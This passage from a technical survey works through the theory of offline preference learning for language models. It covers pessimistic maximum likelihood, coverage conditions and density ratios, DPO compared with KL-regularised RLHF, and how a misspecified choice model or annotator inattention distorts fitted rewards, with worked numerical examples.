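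The coverage factor also depends on a policy's average features, not on each response separately. The earlier policy, which adds one unit of accuracy on half of the prompts and one unit of length on the other half, has u = (½, ½, 0), an estimated gain of 1, and a lower bound of 0.79. A learner that subtracted a margin from each response would compute −0.13 for the first half and −2.13 for the second, and would reject the policy. Zhu and colleagues' version is less pessimistic because a single θ has to account for all the prompts, but this also means the learner can't optimise each prompt separately.

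More data of the same kind helps only where there is already coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest making λ proportional to 1/n, which makes f shrink like 1/√n. With 100 times as many comparisons, λ would be 0.0001 and f would be 0.03. If θ̂ stayed the same, the lower bound for (1, 1, 0) would rise from 1.58 to 1.96, while the bound for (1, −1, 0) would still be −2.24.

### The reference vector

The coverage factor includes the vector v because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The earlier dataset compares only the responses (1, 1) and (1, 0). With v = 0, the coverage factor of (1, 1) on this dataset grows without limit as λ shrinks, whereas with v = (1, 0) it is at most 1.

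Subtracting v leaves a greedy policy unchanged but can change a pessimistic one, so the remark by Zhu and colleagues that it doesn't change the policy isn't true in general. Suppose the estimated weight on the second feature is 0.1, with λ = 0.01 and f = 0.3 as before. If v = 0, the margins for (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 3.015 and 3, and the learner picks (1, 1) because its estimated reward is higher by 0.1, which exceeds the 0.015 difference in margins. If v = (1, 0), the margins are 0.30 and 0, and the learner picks (1, 0). With v = 0, both margins come almost entirely from the uncovered feature that the two responses share, which hides the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards.

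As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. When some features depend only on the prompt, the average feature vector of the reference policy's responses seems a better choice, because every policy faces the same prompts and these features cancel exactly. If prompt difficulty averaged 0.4 but v had a difficulty of 0, every policy would have a margin of at least 1.2 because of a feature that no policy can change.

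### Four responses on which the greedy policy fails

To show that pessimism can be necessary, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, four responses and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The best response is a₄. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂ and reveal the weight on the second feature. Only one, between a₂ and a₃, reveals anything about the weight on the first feature.

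The annotator should prefer a₃ in that single comparison but chooses a₂ with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When this happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂. Either choice loses at least 1 compared with a₄. Theorem 3.9 of the paper therefore gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the greedy policy's expected loss for every n > 1.

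The printed proof covers only n > 500 because it requires enough comparisons to estimate the second weight precisely. That requirement is unnecessary, because whenever θ̂₁ is positive, a₁ has a higher estimated reward than a₄, and a₂ a higher one than a₃, whatever θ̂₂ is. θ̂₁ falls below zero only when the limits on θ combine with a very lopsided run of labels on a₁ and a₂, which happens at most about 2% of the time. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 at every sample size above 1.

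The pessimistic learner avoids a₁ and a₂ because their margin is about f√n. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, this margin stays large however many comparisons there are. The coverage factor of a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), which is at most 1.42, so the bound on the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the problem, with 100 repetitions at each sample size n, which ranged from 10 to 500. The error of θ̂ in the semi-norm fell as n grew, but the greedy policy remained poor. The pessimistic policy's loss tended towards zero.

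The radius in the simulation was presumably much smaller than the one in the theorem. If we set C = 1 and δ = 0.1 in the error bound that defines f, the radius stays above 0.1 until n reaches about 190,000. Until then the learner will usually choose a₃, whose lower bound is 0, and lose 0.1. This is still less than the greedy policy loses, but the theorem's radius is too large for the learner to find the best response with a realistic amount of data.

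The construction is also extreme because only one comparison covers the first feature, however large n becomes. If a fixed share of the comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, the greedy policy would eventually learn to avoid a₁ and a₂ too. The example proves that single-policy coverage isn't enough for a greedy learner, but it doesn't show that greedy learners usually fail.

### No method can do much better

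Theorem 3.10 of the paper gives a lower bound that holds for every method. Consider all problems in which the coverage factor of the optimal policy, with v = 0, is at most some number Λ ≥ 2. If d > 6 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², there is a feature map for which any method loses at least a constant times

Λ·√(d/n)

on one of these problems. The pessimistic policy's upper bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way.

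The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. Annotators usually compare the second response with the third, and compare the first with the third in only a fraction 2/Λ² of cases (2% when Λ = 10). The first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. This gap is too small to detect reliably from so few comparisons, and a method that guesses will be wrong on a substantial fraction of the prompts.

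A large coverage factor is therefore an obstacle that no better algorithm can remove. However, the two bounds match only up to constants, and the upper bound's constant includes 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The lower bound uses small rewards, so it doesn't show whether this growth is unavoidable.

### Rewards that are not linear

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to other classes of reward function, including neural networks, and to comparisons between whole trajectories. The confidence set contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the maximum. The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution μ_ref, which plays the same role as v.

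With no Σ_D available, they define coverage through the reward functions themselves. For a candidate reward r and two trajectories τ⁰ and τ¹, let

e_r(τ⁰, τ¹) = [r*(τ⁰) − r*(τ¹)] − [r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)]

This is the amount by which r underestimates the true reward difference. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

(average of e_r with τ⁰ from the target policy and τ¹ from μ_ref) / (root-mean-square of e_r on the kind of pairs in the data)

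or zero if no r gives a positive value. The coefficient is large when some reward function agrees closely with the truth on the data's pairs but badly underrates the target policy. With N comparisons, the learned policy loses to the target by at most a constant times this coefficient times κ√(log(𝒩/δ)/N), where κ is the inverse of the shallowest slope of the preference curve and log 𝒩 measures the size of the class. For linear rewards, log 𝒩 is of order d up to logarithmic factors, and Zhan and colleagues recover Zhu and colleagues' guarantee with a few extra logarithms.

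If the target policy is the reference, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Zhan and colleagues therefore suggest using one of the two distributions that generated the data as the reference.

The coefficient also depends on the class of rewards the learner considers possible. In the running example, it is infinite for a policy that differs from the reference by (1, −1, 0), because θ and θ′ agree on all the data but differ on this policy. If the class contained only rewards that ignore length, the coefficient would fall to about 1.4 with the same data, because that assumption would rule out rewards that the comparisons had not.

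When the data compare trajectories, they have to cover whole trajectories, and covering the actions at each step isn't enough. Suppose a task has two steps, and each trajectory in the data takes the good action at exactly one of them. Both good actions are common in the data, but the comparisons show only which step matters more, not whether taking both good actions is better than taking one. Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that even when the target policy takes no action at any step more than C times as often as the data do, every method can suffer a loss that doesn't shrink as N grows. Coverage can also get worse quickly as trajectories get longer. A policy that is twice as likely as the data to take each of 20 actions can be about a million times as likely to produce the full sequence.

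### Making pessimism practical

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues point to heuristic approximations from offline reinforcement learning and suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the reference policy already provides some pessimism.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach. It replaces the confidence set with an imagined adversary, who chooses a reward that fits the labels well while giving the learner's policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data. The learner chooses the policy that does best against this adversary. Liu and colleagues prove that this policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover.

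Under mild conditions, the adversary can move first without changing the result, which makes the problem much easier. For each reward r, the best KL-regularised policy π_r satisfies

r(x, a) = β log(π_r(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is also the highest value of the regularised objective on prompt x. The advantage of π_r over the baseline is c(x) minus the baseline's average reward, so c(x) cancels. What remains, apart from a constant, is −β times the average of log π_r(a | x) over baseline responses. This is the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate the baseline. The whole method therefore reduces to the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, plus an imitation loss.

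Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data consist of one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is smallest when b has probability zero, but it doesn't determine how to divide the probability between a and c. One solution gives each of them 0.5, so c becomes five times as likely although no annotator has seen it. The imitation loss falls as the probability of a rises, and the combined method assigns all the probability to a.

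The method would make the same choice if c had a reward of 2, because nothing in the data would show this. This is the usual drawback of pessimism. But imitation also assumes, without support from the comparisons, that the baseline responses are better than alternatives nobody compared them with. This assumption is reasonable when skilled contractors wrote the baseline responses, and less reasonable when the preferred response was only the better of two poor ones.

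In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Liu and colleagues report that their method outperforms DPO on standard benchmarks. They also find that DPO can greatly reduce the probability of the preferred responses, and that the imitation loss limits this decline. DPO already includes a KL penalty, but they argue that the penalty's strength only scales each example's gradient, while the imitation loss changes its direction.

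In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoid the Bradley–Terry model. They keep every reward function that scores no rejected response above the preferred one by more than a tolerance ε. Each label adds one linear inequality, so a standard linear program can search the set. A negative ε requires the preferred response to score higher by at least |ε|.

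We can use such a set pessimistically by minimising θ·u over it. In the running example, suppose every label favours the more accurate and longer response, or the one with the extra citation. If each weight lies between −1 and 1 and ε = −1, the constraints are θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1 and θ₃ ≥ 1. The lowest gain is 1 for (1, 1, 0) and −1 for (1, −1, 0), so the learner again accepts the first response and rejects the second.

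Disagreement between annotators is a problem, however. If even one label on the first kind of pair goes the other way, the constraints become θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ −ε and θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ ε. No θ satisfies both if ε is negative, and if ε is positive they allow either sign of θ₁ + θ₂ equally, even if 99 labels out of 100 agree. Kim and colleagues recognise that conflicting labels can produce trivial rewards and recommend adjusting ε, but a larger tolerance doesn't recover the majority's view in this case, whereas maximum likelihood easily does.

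They also state that their method lacks the kind of optimality guarantee that pessimistic maximum likelihood has. Instead, they bound how often a reward in the set violates the constraint on new pairs from the same source. The bound is 1.2% for 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, and its formula has no term for the number of parameters. Bounds of this form normally hold for a reward fixed in advance, so it is doubtful whether this one applies to a reward chosen after seeing the labels. Either way, it doesn't extend to responses from a newly trained policy.

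### Where pessimism fails

A pessimistic learner can't find a good policy that the data don't cover. The vector (3, −1, 1) also fits the running example's probabilities. If it were the true reward vector, the response that differs from the reference by (1, −1, 0) would have a gain of 4, and the learner would still reject it. With no better-covered alternative, the learner would keep the reference response and gain nothing.

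Developers can't check the coverage condition in advance, because it depends on the features of an optimal policy, which they don't know. But they can compute the lower bound for the policy they end up with. If v is the reference policy's average feature vector and this bound is positive, the new policy is better than the reference with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the model is right.

The lower bound is reliable only if the radius f is large enough. In the running example, f = 0.1 would give (1, −1, 0) a lower bound of 0.59, and the learner would accept it, although the data contain no evidence that it is better than the reference. The theorem's radius prevents this by including the term λB², which extends the set far enough to include other vectors that fit the data. A developer who tunes f by hand can easily set it too small, and the policy will then depend on an arbitrary component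 of θ̂.

The radius also assumes that the preference model is correct. Kim and colleagues give an example with three responses and annotators who always correctly prefer a₃ to a₂ and a₂ to a₁. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this requires infinite reward differences, which a cap on the length of θ rules out. If comparisons between a₁ and a₂ are more than about 40 times as common as those between a₂ and a₃, and nobody compares a₁ with a₃, the capped estimate wrongly ranks a₂ above a₃. Pessimism worsens this error by subtracting a larger margin from a₃. Real annotators disagree too often for this exact failure to occur, but the example shows that a margin for sampling error doesn't protect against a wrong model.

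Curvature in the reward function has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards by using the gradients of the reward in place of features. This adds a term to the squared radius, (α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B², where α₁ bounds the length of the gradient and α₂ bounds how fast the gradient changes with θ. The term doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons, n, grows. With rewards between −1 and 1, B = 2, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.01, the radius never falls below about 0.68 times C. If C = 1, that is more than twice the radius in the running example, and it reduces the lower bound for the well-covered response (1, 1, 0) from 1.58 to 1.04.

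## The case for covering responses rather than features

Full rank, the range condition and single-policy coverage all use features to carry information from the responses that annotators compared to new ones. This is safe only if the reward is linear in those features. Suppose that every comparison in the running example starts from the same short response. Annotators value one extra unit of length at 2, but a second lowers the reward by 3. They value each citation at 1 and ignore accuracy. A linear model fits these data perfectly and predicts a reward difference of 3 for a response with z = (2, 2, −1), but the true difference is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2.

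One way to avoid such errors is to require that the data cover responses rather than feature directions. Under *density-ratio coverage*, the learned reward can be trusted for a policy only if the data contain that policy's responses often enough, whatever their features.

### Density ratios

Let μ(a | x) be the probability that the process that generated the data answers prompt x with response a. In the simplest case μ is the reference policy. The density ratio of a policy π is the largest value of

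π(a | x)/μ(a | x)

over all prompts and responses. Single-policy density-ratio coverage requires this to be at most some number C for one target policy, and all-policy coverage requires it for every policy. The all-policy version is very demanding. Some policy always answers x with a, so μ(a | x) must be at least 1/C for every response, which means that no prompt can have more than C possible responses.

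Density-ratio coverage implies feature coverage. To see this, let p_D be the probability of each pair of responses in the data and p_π its probability when we compare the policy's responses with some baseline. Suppose p_π ≤ C·p_D for every pair. Then for any vector v,

average of (v·z)² over the policy's pairs ≤ C × average of (v·z)² over the data's pairs

because every term on the left has at most C times its weight on the right. (Here Σ_D is the average over the distribution that generated the pairs, not over one finite sample.) The right-hand side is C·vᵀΣ_D v, so the second-moment matrix of the policy's feature differences is at most C times Σ_D. If v is in the null space of Σ_D, both sides are zero. The policy's pairs therefore never differ along v, and the data determine all of their reward differences.

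If the policy's responses and the baseline's are independent and each has a density ratio of at most C, the ratio for pairs is at most C². This bound falls to C if the baseline responses come from the same source as the data.

The proof also works if we replace v·z with the error of any reward model on a pair, linear or not. The model's root-mean-square error on the policy's pairs is then at most √C times its root-mean-square error on the data's pairs. The main advantage of covering responses is that this guarantee holds without any assumption about how rewards depend on features.

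The converse fails. In the running example, a pair with z = (2, 2, −1) never occurs in the data, so a policy that produces such pairs has an infinite density ratio. But if rewards are linear, the data still determine the pair's reward difference. An estimate that is off by e₁ on (1, 1, 0) and e₂ on (0, 0, 1) is off by 2e₁ − e₂ on the new pair, so its squared error there is at most 10 times the average squared error on the data.

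### Why DPO needs to see every response

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use density ratios to compare two ways of training a policy on preferences. Standard RLHF trains the policy against a reward model on freshly sampled responses. DPO instead inserts β log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) into the Bradley–Terry likelihood in place of the reward and adjusts π to fit the labels:

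P(annotator prefers a to a′) = σ( β log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π(a′ | x)/π_ref(a′ | x)) )

Preference labels depend only on the difference in reward between the compared responses, so they constrain the responses' relative probabilities but not their total probability.

Song and colleagues show the consequences in an example with three responses, where the reference policy produces only a₁ and a₂. They generously assume that DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on responses from the reference policy. Their Proposition 4.1 states that some policy satisfies this assumption but has a KL-regularised value of minus infinity.

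The construction multiplies the optimal policy's probabilities of a₁ and a₂ by e^(−√ε/β) and gives the leftover probability to a₃. This lowers the implicit rewards of a₁ and a₂ by √ε, as the assumption allows. For example, suppose a₁ and a₂ have equal rewards, so the optimal policy gives each 50%. With β = 0.2 and √ε = 0.1, the new policy gives each about 30% and a₃ about 39%. The reference policy never produces a₃, so the KL divergence is infinite.

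The KL penalty is infinite because the reference policy gives a₃ a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't do. If the reference policy produced a₃ once in a million responses, the penalty would be only about 1 unit of reward, but the new policy would still write a₃ 39% of the time, however bad that response was.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO could output this policy. If the data compare only a₁ and a₂, the policy minimises the DPO loss, because both implicit rewards are wrong by the same amount and their difference is exactly right. Whether training reaches this minimum from the reference policy depends on the optimiser and on how the policy's parameters are shared between responses.

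All-policy coverage does prevent the failure. Song and colleagues prove that if every density ratio is at most C, DPO's policy falls short of the optimal one by at most a constant times C√ε.

### Why a bounded reward model needs less

Song and colleagues prove a similar bound for standard RLHF under a weaker condition. They assume that the reward model's output lies between −R′ and R′. The closed form for the KL-regularised policy then implies that training can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(2R′/β). A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, so a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times can rise to about 2%, compared with 39% in the DPO example.

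The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most 2R′/β. The data need to cover only the policies within that divergence, a condition that Song and colleagues call local coverage. If C′ is the largest density ratio among those policies, the loss is at most a constant times the product of C′ and the reward model's root-mean-square error. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C′ may itself be exponentially large.

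Fresh samples matter because the KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses. RLHF samples these responses during training and penalises those the reference policy would rarely generate. DPO uses only the responses in the dataset, so it can't detect probability moving to other responses.

The comparison depends heavily on the bound R′. Song and colleagues concede that an unbounded reward model could fail on the same three responses. They consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit.

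### A hybrid method and later findings

Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. It needs no reward model. The researchers tested it on summarisation with two Pythia models and on general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Model and task | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summaries | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
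| Pythia 1.4B, summaries | KL divergence from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | KL divergence from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | MT-Bench average score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarisation results support the theory fairly well, since a direct penalty reduced the divergence and the summaries improved. The chat results are harder to interpret, because HyPO also used a length penalty that DPO's listed settings don't include, and its MT-Bench score only matched the 8.10 that Llama scored before this training. HyPO took 18 hours to train on the chat data, and DPO took 3. In summarisation, HyPO still had a lower win rate than standard RLHF, so Song and colleagues suggested that their theory may not explain all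 the benefits of a separate reward model.

These experiments date from 2024 and used small models. Later work has kept the warning about coverage but added misspecification as another cause of failure. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF and DPO both match the optimal policy's performance when the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail when these conditions don't hold, even if the reference policy covers every response.

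Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, so no policy's density ratio to it can exceed 3. The policy being trained has a single parameter t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises t to favor the first over the third. With β = 1, t ends near 1. The probability of the second response, which has the highest reward, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85.

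DPO's error is close to zero on the comparisons it sees, because t = 1 gives the right reward difference between the first and third responses. Its error is large on pairs drawn from the reference policy, and no value of t gives the right reward differences for all three pairs. The guarantee from Song and colleagues doesn't rule out this failure, because it depends on the error on the reference policy's responses. The failure also depends on the lopsided choice of pairs. With equal numbers of all three, t would fall instead, and the best response would become more likely.

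The October 2026 survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still advises against using DPO when the preference data cover the possible responses poorly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies a version of DPO that collects new comparisons from the current policy instead of relying on a fixed dataset.

### Whole trajectories and single steps

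*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines density ratios for both whole trajectories and single steps in a task with several steps. The trajectory ratio compares how often each complete sequence of states and actions occurs under the policy and in the data, and the step ratio makes the same comparison for each action in each state.

The step ratio can't exceed the largest trajectory ratio. The frequency of a step is the sum of the frequencies of all trajectories that contain it, so its ratio is a weighted average of their ratios. It can be far smaller than the largest one. In the earlier case, where the policy gives each of 20 actions twice its probability in the data, the step ratio is 2 and the trajectory ratio is about a million.

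Zhan and colleagues proved that step coverage isn't enough when annotators compare whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues proved that it is enough, both for labels that give a trajectory's total reward and for DPO, if the policy that generated the data is *Markov*, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state. This assumption makes the two results compatible.

Suppose a learned reward makes errors at individual steps, but these errors add up to zero on every trajectory in the data. If the data come from a Markov policy, the errors also add up to zero on any new trajectory made of covered steps. This is because, under a Markov policy, any route to a state can occur with any continuation from it. The errors must therefore have the same sum on every route to that state, or some combination of route and continuation would have a non-zero total. In the counterexample from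 Zhan and colleagues, each trajectory takes the good action at exactly one of two steps. The second action depends on the first, so the data never combine the two good actions.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, turn the finer count into a guarantee for learning a policy from n comparisons of trajectories. Their method is pessimistic and needs coverage of the best policy only. The main term in its loss is of order

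H²·√(C_step/n)

where H is the number of steps and C_step is the best policy's step ratio. The number of comparisons needed is thus proportional to 2 in the 20-step case, where a bound based on trajectory ratios would have a factor of a million. The formula leaves out constants that depend on the preference model, which presumably include the cost of very strong preferences described earlier.

The factor H² seems hard to improve. Ren and Xie prove that when labels give a noisy total reward, any method's loss can be on the order of H²/√n, even with a step ratio of at most 2. They also show that the gain depends on rewards adding up over steps. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, reducing the expected loss below 1/8 can take at least 2^(H−2) labelled trajectories, or about 262,000 for 20 steps.

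For language models, counting steps instead of whole responses helps little. If each token is a step, the state is the whole text so far. The last state and action identify the complete response, so the step ratio equals the trajectory ratio. Counting steps helps only when different histories lead to the same state, as different sequences of moves can lead to the same position in a board game.

### The reply from those who rely on features

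The main objection to counting responses is that there are far too many of them. Song and colleagues limited summaries to 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ texts of that length, and all-policy coverage requires C to be at least that large.

Covering a single policy is also unrealistic on this measure. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the largest ratio is at least e raised to that divergence. For HyPO's smaller model, which stayed closest to its reference policy, the largest ratio is at least e^27.1, or more than 500 billion. A bound of the form C√ε would then guarantee a loss below 0.1 only if the typical reward error on the data were under a trillionth. The trained models still wrote reasonable summaries, so they must have generalised in a way density ratios don't capture.

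Song and colleagues' own simulations show how features can help. They gave each of 100 responses a random vector of 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best of the 100. The vectors of those 50 responses spanned all 16 dimensions. Both DPO and standard RLHF raised the probability of the best response and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that DPO has no explicit signal to promote good responses missing from the comparisons. When responses share features, comparisons among some of them can still promote others indirectly.

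In an experiment that treated 500 responses as unrelated and compared only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the comparisons did not constrain their rewards. This result may depend on how the policy turns scores into probabilities. With a softmax over one score per response, a plain gradient step raises one compared response's score by as much as it lowers the other's. If all responses start out equally likely, this can only increase the total probability of the compared responses. The paper's formula normalises scores without exponentiating them, which might explain why the experiment found the opposite.

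Even step coverage relies on generalisation. A reward that adds up over steps is a linear reward with one feature for each state-action pair, and the method generalises to new trajectories because they share these features with old ones.

Ren and Xie note that density ratios could be replaced by a measure based only on the functions a learner might use. The coverage coefficient from Zhan and colleagues is already such a measure. If the baseline responses come from the data, it is at most the square root of the trajectory ratio, and for linear rewards it is at most the coverage factor computed from features. In the running example, a policy whose responses all differ from the baseline by (2, 2, −1) has a coefficient of at most √10 if rewards are linear, but an infinite one if any reward function is possible.

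## Whether real reward models behave like linear ones

Density ratios are far too large for language models, so a usable guarantee has to rely on features. Such a guarantee assumes that the true reward is linear in features fixed before training and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Both assumptions are at best approximations. When they fail, the estimated reward difference between two responses can be badly wrong even if their feature difference lies well inside the range of Σ_D.

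### How small errors grow

Suppose the true reward difference on a pair is θ*·z + e, where e is the error of the best linear reward and |e| is at most ε for every pair. To leave out sampling noise, suppose also that we know the true reward difference for every pair in the data and fit θ̂ to these numbers by least squares. If Σ_D has full rank, then

θ̂ − θ* = Σ_D⁻¹·(average of eᵢzᵢ)

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

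|(θ̂ − θ*)·z| ≤ ε‖z‖_{Σ_D⁻¹}

The factor ‖z‖_{Σ_D⁻¹} also multiplies sampling error, but sampling error shrinks as n grows and this error doesn't.

The average of zᵢᵀΣ_D⁻¹zᵢ over a dataset is always d, so the factor is at least √d for some pair in the data. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2020) shows that a learner who can choose which options to test can keep the factor at √d for every option. The learner then finds an option whose reward is within a constant times ε√d of the best. With 4,000 features, √d is about 63, so an error of 0.05 could grow to about 3. Preference datasets that weren't designed to keep the factor small will usually have larger factors.

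A better proof could not remove this growth entirely. In 4,000 dimensions, a million unit vectors can have pairwise dot products all below 0.12 in absolute value. Suppose each is the feature vector of one response, and one special response has a true reward of 1 while all the others have 0. If we set θ* to the special response's feature vector, the linear reward is within 0.12 of the true reward for every response. But if annotators compare only the other responses, they choose each response in a pair half the time, and the fit gives θ̂ = 0. This underestimates the special response's reward by 1, over eight times the largest error of the best linear reward. The full-rank condition doesn't prevent this, because the other responses' feature vectors can span all 4,000 dimensions.

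In the running example's mixture where 1% of the comparisons have z = (1, 0, 0), the factor for (1, −1, 0) is √402, or about 20. If e is at most 0.1 on every pair, the fit can be off by at most 0.3 on (1, −1, 0), because (1, −1, 0) = 2(1, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 0). But if we know only that the root-mean-square error over the data is 0.1, the rare pairs could be off by 1. The fit would then be off by 2 on (1, −1, 0), as large as the true reward difference.

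Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study this problem for general function classes in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Covariate shift means that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Least squares finds the function in the class with the smallest mean squared error on the data. This error is at most ε² if some function in the class is within ε of the true function everywhere. On a policy with a density ratio of C, the mean squared error can be up to C times as large.

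An example with a single feature shows how this happens. In 99% of pairs, the responses differ by 0.1 units and the true reward difference is 0.1. In the other 1%, they differ by one unit and the true reward difference is 0. Setting θ = 0 predicts the reward difference to within 0.1 on every pair. Least squares instead gives θ̂ of about 0.5, because there are so many more common pairs, and its predictions are off by about 0.5 on the rare pairs. A policy that produces only one-unit differences always gets this larger error, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change the fit.

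Amortila and colleagues avoid this growth by comparing candidate functions only at points where their predictions differ substantially. In the example, the predictions of θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 differ by only 0.05 on the common pairs, so only the rare pairs would count and θ = 0 would be selected. But their method is for regression on observed values, not preference labels, and it still needs a finite density ratio so that the rare pairs appear in the data.

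### What the fit recovers when the choice model is wrong

A wrong model of human choice also makes the result depend on which pairs the annotators saw. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited labels, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

average of KL(true preference probability ‖ fitted preference probability)

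where the average weights each pair by how often annotators compare it. If some reward function in the class reproduces all the true probabilities, the fit recovers them on the compared pairs, whatever the weights. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that favours the commonest pairs.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example where fitting scores to preferences reverses a ranking. Three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and no set of scores can match all three, because the gap between A and C would have to be 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 instead of 0.4. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A a score of 0.98, B a score of 1.11 and C a score of 0, which wrongly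 ranks B above A.

If 60% of the comparisons were between A and B and each of the other two pairs made up 20%, the fitted rewards would be 1.14 for A and 0.95 for B, which is the right order. The preferences are the same in both cases, and the comparisons connect all three responses, so Σ_D covers every reward difference between them. The identifiability theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the choice model is correct.

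Pukdee and colleagues also describe a case in which the Bradley–Terry model must hold. In this case, the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two fixed sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The reward for a response is then the log of its probability under the preferred source divided by its probability under the rejected source. Developers can ensure that the Bradley–Terry model holds by building synthetic comparisons this way, but the reward then describes how the two sources differ, which may not be what people value.

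Feature error and choice error can occur together. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The first is the information lost when an embedding gives different responses the same features, and the second is the misfit that arises when pooled preferences don't match any single reward. A better feature map can reduce only the first.

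### Differences that annotators miss

The preferences in Xing's three-response example come from a model of limited attention. For a comparison with true reward difference Δ, the log-odds of the annotator's choice are

η + βΔ

where β ≥ 0 measures how well the annotator notices the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with η = 0 and β = 1 for every pair. If β has some other constant value, the rewards are only rescaled. In the example, β is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C.

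When annotators split almost evenly, the responses may be close in value, or one may be much worse in a way that is hard to see. The second case matters more for safety, since a hurried reader can easily miss a subtle error in medical advice, for example.

Xing proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Any reward function, with any attention β for each pair, reproduces the data exactly if the default η is set to the observed log-odds minus βΔ, where Δ is the reward difference. Even if η is zero everywhere, any reward function that agrees with the majority on every compared pair and has no ties fits the data with suitable values of β. So the data may not determine the size of any reward difference, even one that Σ_D covers.

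Suppose the comparisons in the running example change one feature at a time, so that Σ_D has full rank, and let θ* = (2, 1, 1). Annotators fully notice length and citations (β = 1), but checking accuracy takes effort, so they notice it only partly (β = 0.25). The fitted weights are then (0.5, 1, 1). For a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, the fit predicts a reward difference of −0.5, when the true difference is 1. Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces the variance of the estimate but does not correct this error.

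Attention also affects how informative each label is. When β is known, a label's information about Δ is proportional to β², so pairs with β = 0.1 need about 100 times as many labels as pairs with β = 1 to estimate Δ equally well. Σ_D weights both kinds of pair equally, so it can overstate coverage of differences that annotators rarely notice.

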